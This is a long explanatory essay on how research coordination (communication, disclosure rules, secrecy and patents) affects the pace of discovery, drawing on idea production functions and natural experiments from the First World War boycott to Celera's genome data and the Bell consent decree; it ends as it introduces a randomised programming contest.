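# How the organisation of research affects the pace of AI progress

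## What are research coordination structures, and how can they change the speed of discovery?

A *research coordination structure* is the set of norms, institutions and communication links that determine who works on what and who learns of which results, and when. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, these include the universities, companies and governments that employ researchers, the journals and websites that publish their results, and the customs and contracts that determine what researchers may tell outsiders. Sociologists and economists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether such structures change how fast knowledge grows, or mainly determine who gets the credit and when everyone else learns of the results.

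Preprints, shared benchmarks and company secrecy agreements are three examples familiar to anyone who works in AI. A preprint is a manuscript put online before a journal has reviewed it. A rival group can read it the same day, then drop a project it has made pointless or start one it has made possible. A shared benchmark is a fixed test with public data and public scores, such as a collection of photographs that programs must label. Everyone in the field can see from the scores which method is ahead, and many will then work on that method and that test. A company secrecy agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal the firm's methods. The result stays inside the firm, where it may earn back the money spent on it, and outsiders who could have used it must do without or rediscover it.

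### Five channels

Organisation can change the pace of discovery in at least five ways. One is by reducing duplication, which is effort spent finding what another group has already found or is about to find. Researchers who work separately often reach the same result at about the same time (sociologists call this multiple discovery), so some of their effort may be wasted.

Spillovers can also change the speed of discovery. A spillover is the benefit that one group gets from another group's results without paying for them. This benefit is greater when results spread quickly, because rivals can use a new method in their next experiment instead of hearing about it two years later, when it may already be obsolete.

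Organisation also affects selection, the sorting of good results from bad ones. Peer review, replication and public scores all do some of this sorting, but imperfectly. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that misuse of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 scientific fields. Anyone who builds on such a paper loses time, and bad results affect more people when they spread faster.

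Coordination also affects how researchers spread their effort across approaches. If everyone in a field works on the leading method, the field learns little about the alternatives, one of which may be better in the long run. The links that prevent duplication can add to this problem, because they also show everyone the same leader. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, ran into both problems when they designed a shared record for AI research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments with little human help. Without a common record, agents guess at what is open and repeat each other's work, while agents with a leaderboard crowd around one local optimum. Human scientists may do something similar. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* quotes research which found that AI use in science is associated with concentration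 on popular topics and more overlapping work.

The last channel is the incentive to enter a field and to disclose findings. Funders have to expect a return before they pay for research. A rule that forced every company to publish immediately would speed up spillovers but might leave fewer companies willing to pay for research, so its net effect on the pace of discovery is an empirical question.

### The classic statements

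The best-known argument that communication drives discovery comes from *The Republic of Science*, in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) asked what would happen if every scientist worked in complete isolation. He argued that isolation would not reduce the output of people shelling peas, but it would eventually stop scientific progress. Scientists would work for a while on problems drawn from what they already knew, then run out of problems worth solving.

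Polanyi compared scientific cooperation to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who divide the pieces and work separately achieve almost nothing, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a complete duplicate set is only slightly better, since the team then hardly outdoes its best member. Helpers work faster when they can see one another's progress, because each piece placed opens a next step for the others, without anyone planning the sequence. Polanyi likened this to a market, in which producers and consumers adjust to each other through prices, as scientists do through published results. He concluded that an authority directing scientists from the centre would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

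This is an argument from analogy, and a jigsaw is easier to coordinate than science. A puzzle has one solution, anyone can see whether a piece fits, and everyone can take in the table at a glance. In science people disagree about what fits, and nobody can read everything. Polanyi addressed the disagreement at length. He argued that scientists can judge work in the fields next to their own, and that because these areas overlap, a common standard spreads across science without any superior setting it. He accepted that scientific opinion formed this way sometimes suppresses original work for a time. As an example of the standard at work, he described experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring up to a hundred electron volts of energy to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them anyway, and Polanyi judged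 that they missed nothing by doing so. He said little about the limit on how much anyone can read, which is discussed below.

Polanyi assumed that scientists publish. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton had described the norms behind this in a 1942 essay: findings belong to the whole community (he called this "communism"), scientists judge claims regardless of who makes them, they put knowledge before private gain, and the community tests a claim before accepting it. Norms alone do not explain why an ambitious person would give a discovery away. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David supplied a motive. Under the priority rule, credit goes to whoever announces a finding first, so scientists must disclose a finding to be rewarded for it. Dasgupta and David contrasted this with commercial research, where a firm profits by keeping a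 result secret or patenting it. The priority rule also encourages races, because the runner-up gets very little, and gives groups good reason to hide unfinished work until the paper is ready.

### The idea production function

To say how much any of this matters, one needs a way to connect organisation with speed. Economists use an *idea production function*, a formula that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and from the level already reached. The standard form descends from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

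$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \cdot R^{\lambda} \cdot A^{1-\beta}$$

- *A* is the level of technology, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- *θ* is research productivity, or how much progress a given effort yields at a given level of technology.
- *λ* is the parallelisation exponent. At 1, double the effort gives double the speed; below 1, some of the added effort goes to waste through duplication or congestion.
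- *β* is the difficulty exponent. The larger it is, the faster further improvements get harder to find as technology improves.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both apply this formula to AI. In the second paper, *R* combines human labour with the work of AI systems. Forecasts of AI progress often rest on some version of the formula.

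If a field doubles its research effort, its speed rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is a gain of 41% when λ is 0.5 and 74% when λ is 0.8. To double its speed, the field would need four times the effort when λ is 0.5 and about 2.4 times when λ is 0.8. When λ is 0.5, a reform that raised θ by 41% would therefore increase speed as much as doubling the research effort.

Duplication and the spread of effort mainly affect λ. Suppose there are a hundred equally promising experiments and each group picks one at random, without seeing the others' choices. Some groups will pick the same experiment, so fifty groups cover about 40 different experiments on average, and a hundred groups cover about 63. Doubling the number of groups therefore raises the number of experiments covered by 60%, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.68. If the groups could see and avoid each other's choices, going from fifty groups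 to a hundred would double the number covered, and λ would be 1. If they instead all copied the most popular choice, λ would fall towards zero.

Faster spillovers and better selection mainly affect θ, since the same people get further when they start from the best available results and waste less time on false ones. Incentives for disclosure also affect θ, while incentives to enter change *R*. These assignments are approximate. In the toy example, seeing each other's choices also helps the original fifty groups, and an economist who observed only those fifty would record this as a higher θ.

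The difference between θ and λ matters most over long periods. Dividing the formula by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology, θ · R^λ · A^(−β). When β is above zero, this rate falls as *A* rises unless research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a steady rate *g*, technology growth settles at λg/β, which does not depend on θ. A one-time improvement in θ therefore permanently raises the level of technology but speeds up its growth only temporarily. An improvement in λ also raises the long-run growth rate.

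*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology in the economy at large, with research effort growing by about 4% a year. With these values, technology growth settles at 1.25% a year. Doubling θ would at first double that rate. Ten years later, growth would still be almost 60% above the old rate, and technology would eventually reach a level about a third higher than otherwise, a lead of about 23 years. So even though the formula treats the effect on growth as temporary, it can be very large on any timescale that a planner cares about. Where research effort grows faster than 4% a year, the extra growth fades sooner.

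These arguments depend on measuring the exponents, and attempts to do so have a poor record. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods and finds problems in measuring both research inputs and outputs. A count of researchers in one field misses spillovers from neighbouring fields and improvements in equipment or computing power. Changes in patent law alter what a patent count measures. Often, no available measure of research effort fits the data better than setting λ to zero, which would implausibly mean that effort has no effect. Historical data on inputs and outputs will therefore rarely show what a change in organisation did, so cases where an outside event changed how research was organised are more useful evidence.

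### Pace and volume

The number of papers published is not a reliable measure of the pace of discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor say that publications grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and that the total now doubles about every 12 years. They argue that progress over the same period was constant or slowing, and call this mismatch the production-progress paradox. Part of their evidence is a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, in which scientists rated Nobel-winning work from the 1910s to the 1980s and found the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, despite enormous growth in people and money. They also cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that output per researcher was falling in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

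One explanation is a high β, meaning that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can at best explain slowdowns within fields, because new fields keep opening. They suspect the cause is how research is organised. A scientist can read only so many papers, so when the number of papers grows rapidly, scientists focus on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities that hire and promote by counting publications increase the number of papers further and make risky projects unattractive. If that is right, some of the slowdown that economists attribute to rising difficulty is due to a coordination failure. It would also be a limit on Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, because there would be too many helpers placing pieces for anyone to watch them all.

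The main reply is that the measures of progress are in dispute. Much of the argument concerns a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who found that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their index counts a paper as disruptive when later papers cite it but not the works it cites, and as consolidating when later papers cite both. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues. Its core, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, is that some 970,000 papers had the maximum score, most of them because the database showed no references for them, and that 93% of a random sample of such papers did have references. Older entries had this fault more often, so the past looked more disruptive than it was. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels,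 says that almost the entire decline disappears once the fault is corrected, although the critique's title says only that the fault "can partially drive" it.

Park and his co-authors replied the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they reran the analysis with the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. For wider support, they point to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline, some without using citations. Park and both of his co-authors on the 2023 paper helped compile the list, so it is not independent.

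A deeper objection is that the disruption index may measure the wrong thing even with perfect data. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, took a later study's figures by country and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with more than half of their papers counted as disruptive, which is hard to read as a ranking of breakthroughs. The index also gives no clear answer for AI. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes one study in which AI papers grew more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents grew less disruptive over two decades.

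The evidence from Bloom and his colleagues does not rely on citations, so this dispute does not affect it. It shows that progress *per researcher* has fallen, but the overall pace could still be steady, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the overall trend is less clear than the per-researcher one. Growth in the number of papers or researchers is therefore not enough to show that a field is moving faster.

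### How to measure the pace of AI

AI has better measures of progress than science as a whole, and three are in common use. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By Cunningham and colleagues' simple version of this measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Combined capability indices*, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, merge the scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The *time horizon*, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the index and the time horizon both have flaws. One is a ceiling on the time horizon. METR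 (May 2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

For questions about organisation, algorithmic efficiency is the closest match to *A* in the formula. The capability index and the time horizon also rise when a company buys more chips, so a jump in either may have nothing to do with how researchers share their work. But algorithmic efficiency is also the hardest measure to obtain for the AI companies, where it matters most. Cunningham and colleagues list its growth inside those companies among the biggest unknowns in their model, and ask the companies to publish it.

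## What happened to discovery when scientists lost contact with one another?

Scientists who work closely with the leaders of their field tend to publish more, but this does not show that contact helps, because able scientists seek each other out. Papers that cite the best recent work are also more likely to become famous, but VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas* cautions that this may be because very productive scientists, such as the physicists behind the quantum revolution, mostly cite one another. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which outside events changed conditions for some researchers and not for others. These events include a world war, a political purge, the collapse of a state and the early deaths of famous scientists.

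### The First World War and the boycott of German science

In the summer of 1914 the scientific world split into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much contact the two camps lost. Arrival stamps from Harvard's library show that a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. For the British journal *Nature*, the delay rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott, which lasted until 1926 and kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about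 half of them in 1924 and 1925.

The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the other camp soon fell by about 85%, relative to the share that went to research from their own country. Most of this drop seems to have happened because scientists didn't know what the other side had found, not because they refused to cite it. Hostile scientists would presumably have cited less of the other side's prewar work too, but Iaria and colleagues found that citations to prewar papers did not drop. Scientists in neutral countries did not cut their citations to foreign research either.

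To test whether this ignorance mattered, Iaria and colleagues needed to identify scientists who had lost access to more research than others. For each combination of country and field, they calculated the share of pre-war references that went to research from home, from friendly countries and from enemy countries. They made a separate count for "frontier" research, which they defined as papers in the top 1% of their field by citations up to the present day (they also tried the top 3% and 5%). American biochemists depended heavily on Germany. Of their references to frontier research, 32% went to enemy countries, 12% to friendly countries and 56% to other Americans. For American biologists, the shares were 6%, 27% and 67%.

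They then followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and compared how their output changed after that year. Biologists and biochemists in America lived through the same war, but the biochemists lost access to more of the research they relied on, so the difference in how their output changed is an estimate of the effect of losing that access. After 1914, American biochemists' output fell by about 0.15 papers a year, or 33%, relative to that of American biologists. The output of physicists in Italy, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, fell by 55% relative to that of a field that relied only on frontier research from home.

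Discovery might not have suffered if scientists had stopped writing only their least important papers. To test this, Iaria and colleagues needed measures of quality other than citations, which the boycott had distorted. One was whether a scientist published work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. In fields like American biochemistry, the yearly chance of publishing such work fell by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly equal to the entire pre-war chance of 0.1%. The estimate is coarse because the sample contains only 234 nominees.

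Another measure was *novel words*, such as "isotope" and "hormone", that had never appeared in an earlier title in 160 leading journals. The average scientist introduced one about every 24 years. Iaria and colleagues also counted how often these words appeared in American patents 15 to 30 years later. "Magnetron", which the American physicist Albert Hull introduced in a 1923 paper, appeared more than 9,500 times in later patents, because engineers used the device in radar and microwave ovens.

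The table gives the estimated change in each measure, in standard deviations, for a hypothetical field that had cited only enemy frontier research. Real fields relied on enemy research far less, so their losses were much smaller. Even the Italian physicists' loss in papers was only 0.27 standard deviations. Compared with biologists, American biochemists lost 0.1 standard deviations in papers, 0.07 in novel words and 0.05 in words used in patents.

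| Yearly output per scientist | Frontier = top 1% | Frontier = top 3% | Frontier = top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | −1.73 | −0.78 | −0.38 (weak evidence) |
| Novel words | −1.23 | −0.31 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Novel words used in patents | −1.13 | −0.42 | −0.34 |

Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced the number of papers published about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%, because the top 3% also includes a larger number of less important papers, which dilute the effect. About 45% of the references to the enemy's top 3% went to papers in its top 1%. If only those papers mattered, the estimate for the top 3% would be about 45% of the estimate for the top 1%, or −0.77. The actual estimate is −0.78, so on this rough calculation the papers ranked between the top 1% and the top 3% contributed almost nothing.

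The estimates are too imprecise to take this literally. The 95% confidence interval for the top 1% runs from about −0.5 to −3.0, and with the strictest statistical controls the loss for the top 1% is only 1.5 times the loss for the top 3%. The frontier is also defined with hindsight, since nobody in 1915 could have known which papers scientists would still cite a century later.

In absolute terms, the number of papers produced fell 5 to 15 times as much for scientists of above-median productivity as for those below the median. But the less productive scientists' output fell by a larger percentage from its prewar level.

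The weakest assumption is that fields which relied on enemy research would otherwise have kept pace with the rest. The war took scientists away from their research in many ways, most obviously by putting chemists to work on poison gas. The result changed little when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, controlled for war deaths in each country, or allowed every field in each camp to have its own good and bad years. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate.

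Two findings are harder to reconcile with this explanation. First, scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also published less, though their decline was about half as large as that of scientists who relied on enemy research. Iaria and colleagues think this fits their account, because contact between friendly countries suffered somewhat too. But the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant in their main estimate (p = 0.14), so the evidence that the enemy boycott did additional damage is weaker than the headline result suggests. Second, the scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended, even though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war. These scientists may have missed too much to catch up, or something other than access may have been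 holding their fields back.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. The losses varied widely between universities. Munich dismissed none of its mathematicians, while Göttingen dismissed 10 of its 17. The mathematician David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics in Göttingen any more.

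*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) uses data from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists who remained in departments that had lost colleagues with those in departments that had lost nobody. Waldinger found no evidence that losing brilliant colleagues hurt those left behind, though most researchers would expect it to. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as theoretical physics. He reached the same conclusion about local colleagues in the published version (Waldinger, 2012).

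In the working paper, Waldinger found that, unlike losing a local colleague, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities. The effect was larger for better co-authors and appeared only when the two had written together in the previous four years. These figures are less certain than the result for local colleagues because the abstract of the published version does not include them.

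The dismissals also hurt doctoral students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. An increase in quality of one standard deviation raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that students suffered, while professors did not, because young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their own university.

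The weakest assumption in the analysis of professors is that the dismissals affected them only by removing colleagues. The dismissals may also have improved the remaining professors' chances of promotion or given them a larger share of the equipment, and such gains could hide a real loss. Waldinger looked for changes in incentives and funding and concluded that they were unlikely to explain his results. The comparison of students depends on departments with and without dismissals continuing to attract equally able students. The average student in the sample had changed university about once, so some of the ablest may have left the damaged departments, which would make the estimate too high.

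The remaining professors published as much as before, but German science lost all the future work of those who were dismissed. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18% of their profession and had produced 47% of its output, weighted by citations.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and came to specialise in different subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. They brought results that few Americans knew. If access to new ideas were all that mattered, Americans who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés should have benefited the most.

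In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened to American mathematicians when Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States. Americans in the subjects where the Soviets were strong published less than before, relative to Americans in other subjects, and wrote fewer highly cited papers. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or to stop publishing. The immigrants' own papers filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the immigrants greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

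Iaria and colleagues cite this study as evidence that star scientists can harm others when the number of university posts and journal pages is fixed, because a newcomer who wins a post keeps someone else out of it. Fixed journal space also limits what the study can show about discovery. If journals print about the same number of papers every year, the total can hardly grow, even when the papers get better. Another weakness is the assumption that Americans in other subjects were unaffected. If Soviet ideas helped all American mathematicians, the comparison between subjects would miss that benefit.

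In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran later studied the mathematicians who had stayed behind. They did better when competitors in their own subject emigrated, but worse when they lost a very good co-author. The co-author result agrees with Waldinger's, although the country, decade and reason for leaving were different.

### The deaths of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% compared with that of collaborators of similar stars who lived, and it did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a collaborator's topics were to the star's than on whether the two worked in the same place. Waldinger, who cites an earlier version with a range of 5%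 to 10%, considers the result very similar to his own. He also mentions the economist Alexander Oettl, who found large losses when the dead scientist had been especially helpful to colleagues, not only when he had been very productive.

Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied how such deaths affected whole subfields, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the subfields of 452 stars who died early with similar subfields whose stars survived. After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge the leader of a subfield while that person is alive.

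Sudden deaths are closer to random than wars or purges, so these comparisons are less likely to be distorted by other factors. Their main weakness is that the outsiders would presumably have been doing something else if the star had lived. If they left equally valuable work in another subfield, science as a whole gained less than the subfield did.

### Why the results point in different directions

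The war cut scientists off from new ideas on the other side of the front in 1914, though most professors kept their jobs. When many scientists left Germany in 1933, those who remained could still read the emigrants' papers. German scientists of the time also discussed their research by letter with people at other universities, so they did not depend on local colleagues. This would explain why the war reduced output while losing local colleagues had no visible effect. On this reading, established scientists need access to the best ideas and a few active collaborators, wherever those collaborators live. Students need good people nearby because they are still learning which ideas are worth following.

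Competition explains most of the remaining differences. The Soviet mathematicians brought ideas, but they also needed jobs and journal space. When a star dies, the published ideas remain available, but the star no longer influences what others work on. A change in contact can therefore help or harm a scientist, depending on whether its effect on ideas or on competition is larger. In Waldinger's result for local colleagues, the two effects may have cancelled out, with the remaining professors losing useful conversations but facing less competition. This is plausible because the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union gained when rivals left and lost when co-authors left.

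In terms of the idea production function, the war reduced θ for the scientists it cut off, because the same people got less done without the newest results. When Soviet mathematicians came to America, the number of mathematicians there rose but measured output barely did. That suggests a low λ, which describes how discovery responds to effort, although a fixed number of journal pages would make λ look low even if discovery had sped up.

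It is unclear how much of the wartime result applies today. Iaria and colleagues point out that the internet has made papers easy to get, and that the main difficulty now is finding the frontier research among the millions of papers published every year. A boycott would also be harder to enforce, although governments and companies can still keep researchers apart or withhold results, as some do in AI.

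### Individual output and the speed of a field

These studies all measure how much individuals or groups published compared with others. None measures when a field reached a particular result, which is what matters for the pace of progress. If an American biochemist missed a discovery because his German journals came late, a German may have made it that same year, and the world would have lost only a duplicate. But if many researchers needed the missing paper, the delay to the field could be much longer than a count of papers suggests.

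To estimate the possible delay, suppose that the scientists who lost access made up a third of their field, that their output fell by 33%, and that progress is proportional to output. The field would move at 89% of its usual speed and be about 16 months behind after the twelve years from 1914 to 1926. The true delay would be shorter if scientists elsewhere duplicated some of the lost work, and longer if they slowed down because they lacked the missing results.

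The novel words come closest to measuring progress directly, because each word can first appear in the literature only once. But they show only who introduced a concept. The data don't show whether, if Hull had never written about the magnetron, someone else would have described it a few months later or not for another decade.

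## Do rules for sharing results speed up later work?

The First World War cut scientists off from research whose authors would gladly have shared it. In peacetime, the obstacles are more often deliberate ones, such as patents, licences and contracts that limit who may use a result. When governments, funders or companies change these rules, economists can treat the change as a natural experiment.

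A rule that helps *follow-on work* (later research or products that build on an earlier result) may also weaken the incentive to pay for research.

Licences could in theory solve this problem, but they are hard to negotiate. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, gives the example of a company that owns the rights to a gene and a drug maker that thinks of a diagnostic test based on it. If bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on a price and the test would reach patients. But a drug maker that develops the test before negotiating is in a weak position, because it has already spent the money. If it negotiates first, it must reveal its idea to a company that could copy it. Williams cites a study of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries in which companies agreed only 23% of licences in advance.

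*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) distinguishes *final disclosure* of finished work, as in patents and journal articles, from *intermediate disclosure* of partial results, as in open-source software. Intermediate disclosure lets others build on a result sooner, but the reward for it is weaker because it is harder to say who deserves credit for a small, unfinished contribution.

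### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, began in 1990. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The earlier American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the Bermuda rules could expect it to count against them the next time they applied for a grant.

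The project gained a rival in May 1998, when the scientist Craig Venter and a new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing after that, but the public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft.

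Until then, Celera used contracts to control the genes only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Nobody could pass them on, and commercial users needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would be free by 2003. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

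Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held under these terms with 2,851 genes that first became public in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This simple comparison exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33. She estimates an overall reduction in follow-on work of 20% to 30%. The adjusted gap for papers alone is about 15% of the average, but the gaps for diagnostic tests and for known links between genes and traits are larger.

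Her other two tests are less vulnerable to this problem. In one, she followed each gene over time and found that it attracted about 0.11 more papers a year once Celera's restrictions ended, a large increase given that the average gene attracted 0.24. In the other, she looked only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was sequenced. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as those released in 2002. But scientists had linked fewer of them to a disease or other trait, and this gap persisted for years, although it was statistically significant only in some years. The data are consistent with one extra year of restrictions putting research on a gene permanently one year behind.

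This is closer to a measure of pace than the paper counts in the wartime studies, because it shows when scientists gained the knowledge. But it may not show a loss to genetics as a whole, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, as Williams acknowledges.

The comparison also leaves out any benefit from the race itself. Many observers thought that the public project sped up because of Celera. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, which adds up to roughly 2,300 years of restrictions, or about one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. If competition made the average gene public more than a month sooner, the time gained would exceed the time lost, assuming that all genes are equally valuable. Williams points out that a government could in principle have kept the benefit of the race and avoided the restrictions by paying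 Celera a lump sum to release its genes at once.

### Why gene patents had a different effect

Celera's restrictions were contracts, and most of its applications for gene patents failed. Patents last much longer than those restrictions did, but in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found evidence that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work. They took successful and unsuccessful American patent applications and linked the exact gene sequences in them to later research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable than the others even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have made the effect of patents look better than it was. Sampat and Williams used two methods to remove this bias, and both supported the same conclusion.

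The most likely explanation for the difference is that patents and Celera's contracts restricted different things. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention, so anyone can learn from it. People had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, and even academics were not always sure what those terms allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. If this explanation is right, the harm came more from limits on access to information than from the ownership of commercial rights. However, the two studies cover different sets of genes, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

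### Engineered mice and Bell's patents

In two other cases, an outside body made existing inventions easier to use. The first involved genetically engineered mice, which laboratories use to study disease. The chemical company DuPont held rights to certain types, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that made them cheaper for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked individual mice to the papers about them, then compared how follow-on research changed for mice covered by the agreements and for other mice.

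Research on the affected mice increased significantly. Williams, citing a 2008 draft of the study, puts the increase in citations at 20% to 40%. Most of the growth came from scientists taking the research in more varied directions. According to the published article, many of them were new to working with these mice, and easier access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created. In this case, openness helped later work without visibly weakening the incentive to do the original work. This may be because academics who create a mouse are rewarded mainly with recognition, which grows when more people use the mouse, so a company that depends on licence fees might respond differently.

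The second case began when the US government sued Bell, the national telephone monopoly, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order agreed as a settlement, which required Bell to license all its existing patents without charging royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies and found that the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

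The 2020 version of the study found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Bell both ran the telephone network and made equipment for it, so a newcomer with free access to Bell's patents may still have had few customers. Companies in other industries could use the same patents to make products for markets that Bell did not control.

Bell's patents were already public, so the decree gave other companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. This permission mattered, although Sampat and Williams found no such effect for genes. One possible reason for the difference is that a single dominant company, Bell, owned all the patents, and small companies may have been reluctant to challenge it or unable to negotiate with it. The decree covered only inventions that Bell had already made, so it does not show whether companies would spend less on research if they expected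 governments to cancel their royalties regularly.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications that it considered important to the war effort. An inventor who received one could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the office withheld the American patent. The office cancelled the orders en masse at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to the inventions and the companies behind them.

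Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time. In an earlier version of Gross's paper, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a bulletin from an American think tank. An application from 1940 could have stayed secret for about five years, while one from 1945 would usually have been made public within months. The difference may reflect lasting harm from the delay, as in Williams's study of genes. But the inventions of 1945 may have been more useful to postwar industry for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

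The orders also affected what companies chose to work on. Gross found that companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other areas of technology, and some stopped patenting for a time. This was especially true of companies outside the government's wartime research programme. The shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

Secrecy orders took away both the inventor's reward and everyone else's access to the invention. A company that keeps its own methods secret, as some AI companies do, can still profit from them, so Gross's results on follow-on work are more relevant to such companies than his results on incentives. He also found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

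### A programming contest with three disclosure rules

In all these cases, the rules applied to results that already existed, and none of the studies could compare people who shared their work in progress with people who solved the same problem alone. Boudreau and Lakhani made that comparison in a randomised experiment. Participants had to write an algorithm, which makes the experiment the closest of these studies to AI research.

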